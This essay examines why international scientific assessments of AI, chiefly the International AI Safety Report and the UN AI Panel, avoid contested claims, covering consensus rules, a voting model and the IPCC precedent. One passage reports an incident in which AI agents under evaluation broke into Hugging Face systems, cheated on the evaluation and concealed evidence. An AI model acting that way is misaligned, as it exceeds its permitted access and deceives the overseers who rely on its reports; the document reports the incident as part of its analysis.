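# Why international scientific assessments of AI tend to avoid contested claims

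## The international reports on AI and who produces them

International scientific assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are reports in which appointed experts review existing research on the technology for governments and other decision-makers. One of the two main series is the International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Report), which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and has appeared in two full editions. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel), which published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. He is a Canadian computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

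Bengio is also among the best-known people to warn publicly that AI could end in catastrophe. In May 2023 he and Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow Turing laureate, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first of the international reports, the UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared a year later with Bengio as chair. Its summary has a single sentence on whether humanity might lose control over AI with catastrophic results, saying that experts hold different views.

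Something similar but milder happened in July 2026. In the press release for its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, called the risks "to our species" too high. The *Preliminary Report*, which the 40 members put their names to, was more guarded. In it, the panel warned that the gap between fast-growing capabilities and weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). But the executive summary has no counterpart to Ressa's phrase about the species, and the panel promises there to avoid undue bias towards either optimism or pessimism.

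A scientist who believes a contested claim can still report accurately, and without being insincere, that colleagues do not. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that Bengio, at an event in New York in September 2026, separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and placed the disagreement among experts in the second area. Other Panel members at the event criticised apocalyptic language. Disagreement among the authors and the kind of document they agreed to write are therefore both possible reasons the reports avoid contested claims.

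### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a summary and evaluation of existing research on a subject, written for people who have to make decisions. It involves no new experiments. The UN resolution that set up the UN AI Panel gives the panel's members the task of "synthesising and analysing existing research", as worded in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

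A research paper reports a new result, and usually a small group of authors stands behind it. They can make bold claims because other researchers will test them. An assessment has no new result to defend and instead judges how much other researchers' results establish. The distinction is a little blurred in practice. For the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) worked out capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is more than a review of published work.

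Before the UN had a scientific panel on AI, it had a body that made policy recommendations. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI worked from 2023 to 2024, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed that states create both a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Scientific assessments do not give policy advice. The UN AI Panel's reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means that the members may inform a policy choice without recommending one. The AI Safety Report is written under a similar restraint. In its pages on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers that keeping AI out of critical environments may reduce its benefits and that letting it in broadly may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate, but they recommend neither option.

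Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so the signatories have no dissenters to accommodate. An assessment's members are chosen before the text is written, usually by people who want a varied group. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University were both senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report, and Sayash Kapoor was a member of its writing group. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, so it is hard to imagine all three signing the same open letter on extinction.

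### From Bletchley Park to the AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending states mandated a shared report on the science of advanced AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. His team published the interim report on 17 May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in France. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), in time for a summit in India later that month.

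The two full editions do not cover the same ground. In 2025 the writers also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026 they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so as not to duplicate the work of the UN AI Panel. Eight topics remained:

- criminal use of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
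- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on the labour market
- effects on human autonomy

Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose this focus because policymakers struggle most where scientific understanding is most limited. A report on the least settled questions in a field will contain more statements of disagreement than a report on the whole field would.

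More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 wrote it, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and another 24 served as senior advisers. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of a separate Expert Advisory Panel, which commented on the drafts (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The nations include China but not the United States. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Reviewers from civil society and industry also read the draft, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which develop the systems under review. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal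 that Bengio founded, supplied the secretariat.

The writers had full discretion over the content, but not over how they presented it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice summarises principles and procedures under which they should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively. The phrase "experts disagree" therefore appears partly because the writers were instructed to report disagreement. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer, or any government that supported it.

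### The UN AI Panel

UN member states took up the Advisory Body's proposal for a scientific panel in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and the governance of AI. Negotiators in New York then worked out the details through a first draft and four revisions, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution established the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties at which the Panel presents its report.

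An open call for members drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They are 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regions, with at most two of any one nationality; the United States and China have two each. They serve three-year terms, according to the Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Members serve in a personal capacity, but they can be company employees. Joëlle Barral, one of the members who spoke against fear in September, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Besides Bengio, two members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, also advised on the 2026 AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two series is not wholly independent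 evidence.

The Panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, and released the preliminary report on 1 July. Its findings cover seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Because time was short, the members concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks rather than trying to consider them all. They also discussed how AI differs from earlier technologies, calling it "distinct". The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page links the next annual report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

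The Panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, and it published the first on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned, cheating on the evaluation, and went to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is blunter than the July report and states that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Yet the members distinguished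 what the incident had shown from what might follow in more capable systems, and they did not predict a severe loss of control.

### The climate panel as a model

People most often compare these two with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988 and to which 195 governments belong. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit climate change. They complete a full round every five to seven years. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, a step that neither AI series has. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, cites the climate and biodiversity bodies as precedents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s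 AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that such bodies can spur collective action when they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and that they lose authority when they do not. Others doubted that every part of the model would suit AI. While states were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed different voting rules, arguing that an AI panel would touch on a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel.

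| | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | States at the 2023 Bletchley summit; the UK government chose the chair | UN General Assembly | Its 195 member governments |
| Who writes it | Independent writers under Bengio, with advice from nominees of states and international organisations | The Panel's members, in a personal capacity | Scientists whom governments and observer organisations nominate and the IPCC's Bureau selects |
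| How many people | Over 30 writers; over 100 experts in all | 40 | About 700 authors in the sixth assessment |
| Scope | General-purpose AI; since 2026, emerging risks only | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain | Climate science, impacts and adaptation, mitigation |
| How often | Roughly yearly | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between |

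The last row reflects how fast AI is changing. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least eight times during a five-year IPCC cycle.

### Three basic terms

*General-purpose AI* means AI systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Narrow, or task-specific, AI is limited to one task, such as screening eye scans for disease. Chatbots and AI agents are familiar examples of general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models of that type to several other problems in biology. Both AI series deal mainly with general-purpose AI, although the UN AI Panel also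 reports on narrow systems in medicine and farming.

The AI Safety Report uses *loss of control* in a strict sense, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The September brief of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it more loosely, as people having no reliable way to steer, rein in or shut down an autonomous AI system. If an agent escaped from its test environment and its developers shut it down a few days later, the case would fall outside the first definition, because the developers regained control, but arguably inside the second. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the stricter sense.

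The *evidence dilemma* is that policymakers who act early must rely on weak evidence, while those who wait for strong evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues say that early action can entrench measures that do not work and that delay can leave society exposed. In its July summary, the UN AI Panel mentions only the risk of delay, though its members later call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

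Assessors face the same problem as the governments they write for. The 2026 AI Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach is evidence of a kind that the report could not have included, though it does not refute the report's judgement, which used the stricter definition. The UN AI Panel's brief on the breach came about two months after the disclosure.

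## What consensus means and how it limits a text

In June 2026 Maria Ressa recommended the AI Safety Report to the UN General Assembly as a significant source of scientific knowledge and consensus, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Under the report's founding rules, however, the chair makes the final decision whether or not the contributors agree. Ressa's own panel had no such arbiter, and its forty members had just spent weeks negotiating a text with one another.

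People use the word "consensus" for both procedures because it has several meanings. These meanings differ in how many people have to accept a sentence and what happens when one of them refuses, which affects which contested claims can appear.

### Five ways of agreeing a text

*Unanimity* means that every member accepts the text, so a single refusal blocks a sentence.

*Absence of sustained objection* is a weaker requirement. Members do not have to approve of the text, but they have to stop opposing it. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical standards, defines consensus roughly this way, as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Some committees use a written version called a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes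 unless somebody objects before a deadline. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), a European Union regulation for the EU's expert panel on AI, provides for voting by silence procedure.

Diplomats do something similar when they adopt a resolution without a vote, as the General Assembly did when it founded the UN AI Panel in August 2025. That consensus need not have meant that every state was in favour. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative registered a "strong objection" to the Panel's establishment, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

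*Broad consensus* is general agreement on a text as a whole, which people can give without endorsing every point in it. The phrase doesn't specify a number, so a reader can't tell whether one signatory out of forty dislikes a particular sentence or eight do.

*Majority rule* does specify how many members must agree. Members of the EU's panel adopt their rules of procedure by simple majority. In its 2025 proposal for the UN, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a higher threshold. An Advisory Council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary, and could change the language by the same majority.

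Under a *chair's final say*, contributors advise the chair, who decides on the text. Nobody else can block a sentence, although a chair who wants the report to be influential has reasons to take disagreement seriously.

### The rules of the three bodies

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the UN AI Panel, sets the number of members and the length of their terms and provides for the election of two co-chairs, but it contains no rule for agreeing on a text. Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed operating principles. The Panel therefore had to make its own rules, whereas a plenary of member states sets the IPCC's. When the Assembly appointed the members, the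 British representative urged them to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

At the June briefing, the European Union's representative asked how the Panel settled real scientific disagreements. Bengio replied that the members listen to each other and seek consensus, which sometimes means writing about what a sufficient majority agrees on. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members had discussed what would happen if one of them disagreed with a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and approve or reject it, and that the report would list any rejections at the end. No member rejected it. Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto what the majority thinks.

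He did not fully explain how individual sentences were handled. The sign-off applied to the complete report, and he did not say how large a "sufficient" majority was. Ressa added that any member could challenge wording, supply evidence or record that they could not support a formulation, and that such dissent "stays visible". She did not say whether readers or only colleagues would see it.

In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims "a broad consensus among its members" but says members are not expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). They also describe their mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, so it does not require them to leave out disputed matters. According to the panel's FAQ, the UN does not have to approve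 the findings, so only the forty members have to agree.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gave the chair of the AI Safety Report ultimate responsibility and final decision-making authority, with advice from the Expert Advisory Panel. Those rules covered the first report, but the 2026 edition repeats the clause on ultimate responsibility. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the advisers nominated by countries provided "technical feedback only". The writers considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". An adviser from China or Brazil could therefore argue against a sentence but had no power to remove it. The UK government had said that the guiding principles were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but the IPCC does not give a single scientist the final say.

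The IPCC has the most explicit duty to seek agreement. Under the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, its member governments must use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus when they approve, adopt or accept a report. If they judge consensus impossible, those who disagree explain their views and can ask to have them recorded. Differences over science go in the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the meeting. The written rule therefore does not require strict unanimity, but governments go through the summaries line by line and rarely leave a difference unresolved.

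"Consensus-based" therefore describes the IPCC best. It describes the UN AI Panel reasonably well, if it doesn't imply that every member accepted every sentence, and the AI Safety Report only loosely. A formal need for agreement cannot fully explain caution on contested claims, because the AI Safety Report has no such rule and its interim summary was still very guarded about a catastrophic loss of control. Instructions to report disagreement, and a wish to be acceptable to many readers, can make writers similarly cautious even when nobody holds a veto.

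### A worked example with forty members

The wording a group agrees on depends heavily on its rule for reaching agreement, as a small model with invented numbers can show. Suppose forty people are drafting a sentence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and they rate possible wordings by strength from 0 to 10. The sentence at 3 might be "Some researchers consider a catastrophe possible." At 5 it might be "AI may lead to a catastrophe," at 7 "A catastrophe is a serious prospect without better safeguards," and at 9 "A catastrophe is likely."

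Each member has a ceiling and accepts any wording up to that strength but nothing stronger. The ceiling is 3 for four members, 5 for fourteen, 7 for sixteen and 9 for six.

If all 40 members must accept the wording, its strength can be at most 3, because the four most cautious members refuse anything stronger. If their opinions stay the same but only 90% of them (36 people) must accept, the limit rises to 5. A simple majority raises it to 7, which 22 members accept.

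The example so far assumes that every member prefers a weak sentence to an unacceptable one, so some wording always passes. But members can also object that a sentence is too weak. Suppose that ten of the members with ceilings of 7 or 9 reject anything below 6 because they think a mild warning would mislead governments.

| Rule | Acceptances needed | Strongest wording that passes | The same, when ten members reject anything below 6 |
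|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 40 | 3 | None |
| 90% | 36 | 5 | None |
| Two-thirds | 27 | 5 | 3 |
| Simple majority | 21 | 7 | 7 |

Under unanimity, no wording is now both weak enough for the four and strong enough for the ten. No wording passes under the 90% rule either, because the ten are more than enough to block a sentence. Under the two-thirds rule, wording 5 has 26 supporters left, one too few, while 30 members still accept wording 3. If the drafters take the strongest wording that passes, the ten end up with a weaker sentence because they held out for a stronger one.

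When no wording of a claim gains consensus, the drafters can omit it. This is quick, and readers may never notice, because the text doesn't show whether the drafters rejected the claim or never discussed it.

Members who disagree about a claim can also blur it by choosing words that each side reads differently, such as "may". A statement that something may lead to catastrophe is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%, so a cautious member can read it as a remote possibility and a worried one as a warning. The UN AI Panel's July report has a sentence of this form about the gap between capabilities and risk management. Scientists who have no good estimate also naturally use "may", so the wording doesn't show that the members were trying to hide a disagreement.

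Drafters can also report the disagreement. All forty members can accept the sentence "experts disagree about how likely this is", because it is true whoever turns out to be right. Drafters can therefore use it when every substantive wording has failed. But the same sentence could describe a split of 36 to 4 or 20 to 20, so readers learn little from it unless the drafters add who disagrees, about what, and in what numbers.

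#### Why ordinary sentences get lost too

Strict unanimity also removes sentences that hardly anyone disputes. Suppose a group has forty members, and each independently accepts a given sentence with probability 0.95. The chance that all forty accept it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If the group tolerates up to four dissenters, the chance that the sentence survives rises to about 95%.

The size of the group accounts for much of this. The members of the UN AI Panel first drafted in seven working groups, which had about six members each if nobody belonged to more than one. All six would accept the same sentence 74% of the time, but the other thirty-four members would then have to accept it too.

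If each member accepts a contested claim with probability 0.7, the chance of at most four dissenters falls to about 0.3%, whereas a simple majority would accept the claim more than 99% of the time. Tolerating a few dissenters thus prevents stray objections from blocking a claim, but a panel that has given up the veto, as Bengio says his has, can still publish almost nothing that 30% of experts would dispute.

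#### What the model leaves out

Ceilings are fixed in the model, but real members change their minds, and the point of discussion is to move their ceilings up or down. Ressa told the Assembly that forty brilliant people do not agree easily but that their brilliance makes disagreement more precise. That precision can be enough to reach agreement, since a member who first rejects a whole paragraph may find that they object to only one verb.

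The model treats each sentence separately, but members can trade one sentence for another. Somebody who cares most about unequal access to AI might accept a stronger sentence on loss of control in return for a stronger one on access. Such bargains were at least possible on the UN AI Panel, because the debate ran from risks to opportunities and, as Ressa described it, members from the global South spoke strongly in favour of looking for opportunities. Bargaining can bring in claims that would fail alone, and can leave the final text with an emphasis that no member would have chosen.

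The assumption that experts' views are independent is false. Experts read the same papers, and people from one discipline tend to accept or reject a sentence together. If all forty always voted alike, a sentence that each had a 95% chance of accepting would win unanimous approval 95% of the time instead of 13%. The true figure for most sentences must lie between the two, so a large panel loses fewer ordinary sentences than the calculation suggests. The difference is smaller when the panel is as mixed as the UN's.

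Ressa estimated in June that the members had roughly a month to argue everything out. A deadline like that favours omission, because cutting a sentence takes a minute and agreeing on its wording may take several meetings. But objecting is tiring, so a member with mild doubts about many sentences will probably fight over only a few.

### "The floor of our concern"

At the launch on 1 July 2026, Ressa told reporters that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts' transcript of the recording. She explained that forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center" rather than drift toward the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Everything in the report had met that standard, she said, and was "the minimum we all agree on". She had used the phrase about the floor at the General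 Assembly twelve days earlier, before the report was public, after remarking that "consensus has a cost".

Her account is valuable because she took part in the negotiations and describes a general pressure towards milder text. However, it does not distinguish between two places where a text could end up, the centre of the group and the minimum that everybody accepts. In the worked example, the centre is 7, the ceiling of the middle members, and the minimum is 3. A panel that builds toward the centre will write a stronger report than one that stops at the minimum. The arrangement Bengio described, with consensus as the aim and no veto, would allow a report between the two.

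Read literally, "the minimum we all agree on" also conflicts with the disclaimer, which lets members sign without endorsing every point. In The National's report on the launch, Ressa says a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, which is more consistent with the disclaimer. It would be unfair to read a spoken answer as strictly as a legal text, but readers who quote the floor remark as evidence that all forty experts accepted every finding are claiming more than the Panel does in print.

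If everybody accepts a warning, every member is at least as worried as it expresses, but the remark does not imply that all of them are privately more worried. In the example, the text exactly matches the concern of the four members who stop at 3. The Panel members who criticised apocalyptic language in September may well be close to that position.

The need for agreement weakens reassuring claims in the same way. If the disputed sentence were that AI companies have the risks under control, the worried members would accept only a weaker version, and unanimity would limit the text to that version. A consensus text therefore states the minimum that all members accept, whether the claim is hopeful or worrying. Whether the reports are too mild on balance depends on how serious the risks really are, as well as on the rule.

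Ressa said in both June and July that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. She told the Assembly that members had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines on the overwhelming majority of issues. In terms of the model, nearly every member was likely to accept most sentences, and the pressure toward the minimum applied to a smaller number of disputed ones. A reader can therefore rely more on the core facts in such a report than on conclusions drawn from what it leaves out.

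### Shared belief and joint acceptance

Philosophers who study expert groups distinguish *shared belief*, in which the members all believe a statement, from *joint acceptance*, in which they agree to let it stand as the group's position. The idea of joint acceptance comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. On her account, people who have jointly accepted a view owe it to one another not to contradict it when they speak as members, but they need not believe it themselves. A committee that settles on the midpoint between two estimates can jointly accept a number that none of its members thinks correct.

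John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of science, applied this idea to a panel of geneticists in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the mid-1950s, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public, the US National Academy of Sciences asked the panel to assess the hereditary effects of radiation. The geneticists agreed that radiation causes mutations and that most mutations are harmful, but they disagreed considerably about how much harm a given dose would do to a population. Their 1956 report nevertheless recommended a common limit, which was that people's reproductive organs should receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from man-made sources before age 30.

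Beatty examines how the geneticists weighed presenting a united position against describing their differences accurately. They were concerned about their credibility and authority as experts, and an open quarrel about how much harm radiation caused might have damaged both. So they had reasons to mask disagreement that were separate from the evidence. A reader of such a report learns what the group was willing to say together, but may mistake it for what each geneticist had concluded.

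The geneticists needed a single number because they were recommending a dose limit. The AI assessments, by contrast, are not allowed to recommend policies, and they can describe two positions without resolving them. The pressure to agree is therefore weaker, at least in principle, than in the case Beatty studied.

The co-chairs of the UN AI Panel often distinguish their own views from the panel's. At the launch, Ressa said "me speaking not as a panel chair" before suggesting that citizens should take up the matter if governments failed to act. When answering a question about urgency, Bengio raised the possibility that AI might design its own successors. He mentioned that people in companies forecast this in 18 months to two years, but said that as a researcher he was agnostic. Ressa's warning about risks "to our species", which the United Nations published under her name, is also a personal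 statement. On Gilbert's account, a member can honestly express a stronger view than the group's, provided that listeners can tell the member is not speaking for the group.

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore, a political theorist, argue that expert groups should not try to be unanimous. They think that a lack of unanimity is no good reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity damages both the group's deliberation and its openness to the public. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and a persistent minority improves that discussion when the others cannot simply dismiss its arguments. They propose *deliberative acceptance*, in which the dissenters remain unconvinced but grant that the group has heard their case properly and let the majority's view stand as the group's position. The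 group then reports accurately how far its members agree.

Two of the conditions are at least partly present in the UN AI Panel's procedure. Members could refuse the text without blocking it, and a refusal would have been public. Nobody refused, so the report names no minority and gives no account of which passages divided the members. Everyone may have been content, or a member with two or three serious objections may have thought rejecting the entire report too drastic. Allowing members to dissent from single findings, as some reformers favour, would distinguish these cases.

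Boaz Miller, a philosopher of science, asks in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) what an outsider may conclude from agreement among experts. Agreement alone proves little, because researchers may agree for many reasons, including a common bias or a common opponent. Miller's answer is that consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He gives three conditions for this:

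- *Social calibration*: the experts mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree come from varied backgrounds, which makes a shared bias or interest a less likely explanation.

The forty members of the UN AI Panel come from 37 countries and from fields as far apart as physics and law. By Oweke's count in the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of them hold their main positions at large American technology companies, so no single employer or sector explains the members' agreement that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. Given how much the members differ, the evidence is probably the best explanation.

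Calibration is more doubtful, because a computer scientist, an economist and a human rights lawyer have different ideas of what counts as strong evidence. Bengio told reporters that even economists reach different conclusions about AI because they imagine different futures for it. "Loss of control" has a stricter meaning in the AI Safety Report than in the Panel's September brief. People can sign the same sentence about it while having different events in mind, in which case their agreement is partly just about wording.

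The kind of evidence also varies from claim to claim. Researchers can establish a present fact, such as the concentration of computing power in two countries, by counting machines. Claims about what much more capable systems would do rest on laboratory tests of present systems, extrapolation and argument, which experts weigh differently. The agreed wording may then reflect negotiation more than knowledge, especially if the members settled it late and under a deadline. The claim may still be true, but the number of people who signed it supports it less than it would support a count of machines.

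Miller's conditions don't help with a claim missing from the text. The members may have judged it false, five of them may have refused every wording, or they may have run out of time in June.

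## What the involvement of governments changes

A claim can be missing from an international report because a government kept it out, even if the experts agreed on it. Governments can write the report's *mandate*, which sets its subject and limits, and choose the experts. Later they can comment on drafts and approve the final wording. A state that helps write the mandate can exclude a whole subject before anybody has examined the evidence, and one that approves the wording can have a sentence removed after the experts have settled it.

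| Power | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the mandate | States at the Bletchley summit asked for the report; the writers later narrowed its scope | The General Assembly, by resolution | Member governments, who also agree the outline of each report |
| Choosing the experts | The UK chose the chair; states nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints it | Governments nominate authors and elect the Bureau that selects them |
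| Commenting on drafts | Yes, through the advisers they nominate | No formal review; the Assembly questions the co-chairs up to twice a year | Yes, in a formal government review |
| Approving the words | No | No | Yes, line by line for the summary for policymakers |

Governments hold all four powers only in the IPCC. By design, they do not have the fourth in the UN AI Panel. In the July briefing, according to UN Transcripts, Bengio mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary and said that people who had witnessed it advised the Panel to keep science separate from policy.

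### How governments approve a climate summary

IPCC authors write the full assessment, which can be well over a thousand pages long. Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments review the second, along with an early version of the summary for policymakers. Governments then send written comments on the final draft of the summary, so the authors know most of the objections before the approval meeting starts.

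The meeting, or plenary, usually takes about a week and often runs into the night. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A co-chair of the working group shows a sentence on a screen and invites comments.
2. Delegates propose changes, and the authors tell them whether each change would still match the underlying chapters.
3. If nobody objects any longer, the co-chair brings down the gavel and moves to the next sentence.
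4. If the objections continue, a smaller *contact group* of delegates and authors takes the passage away and looks for a compromise.
5. The contact group returns with new wording, or with a proposal to delete the passage, and the plenary considers it again.
6. After the last line, the governments approve the summary and *accept* the full report. By accepting it, they agree that it is a comprehensive and balanced account, without having debated its text line by line.

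The summary must be consistent with the chapters, so delegates cannot add a finding that the authors are unable to support. But the rule does not require the plenary to keep a finding because it is well supported, so approval mainly lets delegates delete or soften findings.

Delegates have ceilings, like the experts in the worked example, but a delegate's ceiling may depend on national interests as well as the evidence.

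In return for the power to approve the text, governments commit themselves to its findings. Once a government has approved a sentence, its ministers cannot easily claim that scientists imposed it on them. No government has made a comparable commitment to the findings of either AI series.

### The mitigation summary of 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on mitigation, or ways of limiting climate change. The draft contained figures and text that sorted countries into four income groups. Similar figures remain in the report's Technical Summary, a longer document that governments do not approve line by line. They show each group's total and per-person emissions, and compare emissions counted where fuel is burned with emissions counted where goods are consumed. Most of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries,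 a group that includes China and Brazil.

Several developing countries objected to the income groups. The 1992 UN climate convention instead separates industrialised countries with heavier obligations, listed in its Annex I, from all others. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea are outside Annex I, but the World Bank classifies them as high-income. At the time, diplomats preparing the 2015 Paris Agreement disagreed about whether to keep the convention's division. A reader who saw emissions sorted by income might well conclude that some countries outside Annex I should do more. The objecting countries feared that the IPCC would in effect settle a question that belonged to the negotiations.

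Other governments wanted to keep the material, but the two sides could not agree on a version, so the figures and related text were removed. The published summary divides past emissions by gas and economic sector, but not by income group.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter behind the section on international cooperation, complained in a public letter to the co-chairs that delegates had also removed almost three quarters of that section. By his account, they rejected any passage that might weaken their position in the climate negotiations.

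Several of the authors published their views in *Science* that July. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014), David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi considered the deletions a loss, because policymakers need to know which kinds of countries account for the growth in emissions. They wanted researchers to develop more rigorous ways of grouping countries.

Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha were less inclined to call the episode political interference with science. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014), they pointed out that choosing between accurate ways of presenting data can have political consequences. For example, a chart of emissions growth since 2000 draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 draws attention to Europe and the United States. A delegate could reasonably object to using either chart alone,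 even if both are accurate.

Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs in Berlin, and his colleague Jan Minx defended the cooperation between scientists and governments in *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values* (2014). They compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to the navigators who use the maps. Because facts and values are hard to separate in policy questions, they thought the two groups need to talk to each other. As co-chair, Edenhofer had a stake in the procedure, but he also knew its drawbacks better than most.

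Governments met again that autumn, in Copenhagen, to approve the summary of the IPCC's Synthesis Report, which combined the findings of all three working groups. The political scientist Kari De Pryck studied this meeting in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021). The draft included a box on the article of the UN climate convention that commits states to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The delegates could not agree on its contents, and the box was dropped. In De Pryck's account, authors and delegates construct the consensus together during the meeting by rewording, moving or dropping passages.

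Experts did not dispute the income figures, which only required adding up emissions by income group. Governments with the power to approve a report can therefore remove findings that are awkward for states, whether or not scientists disagree about them.

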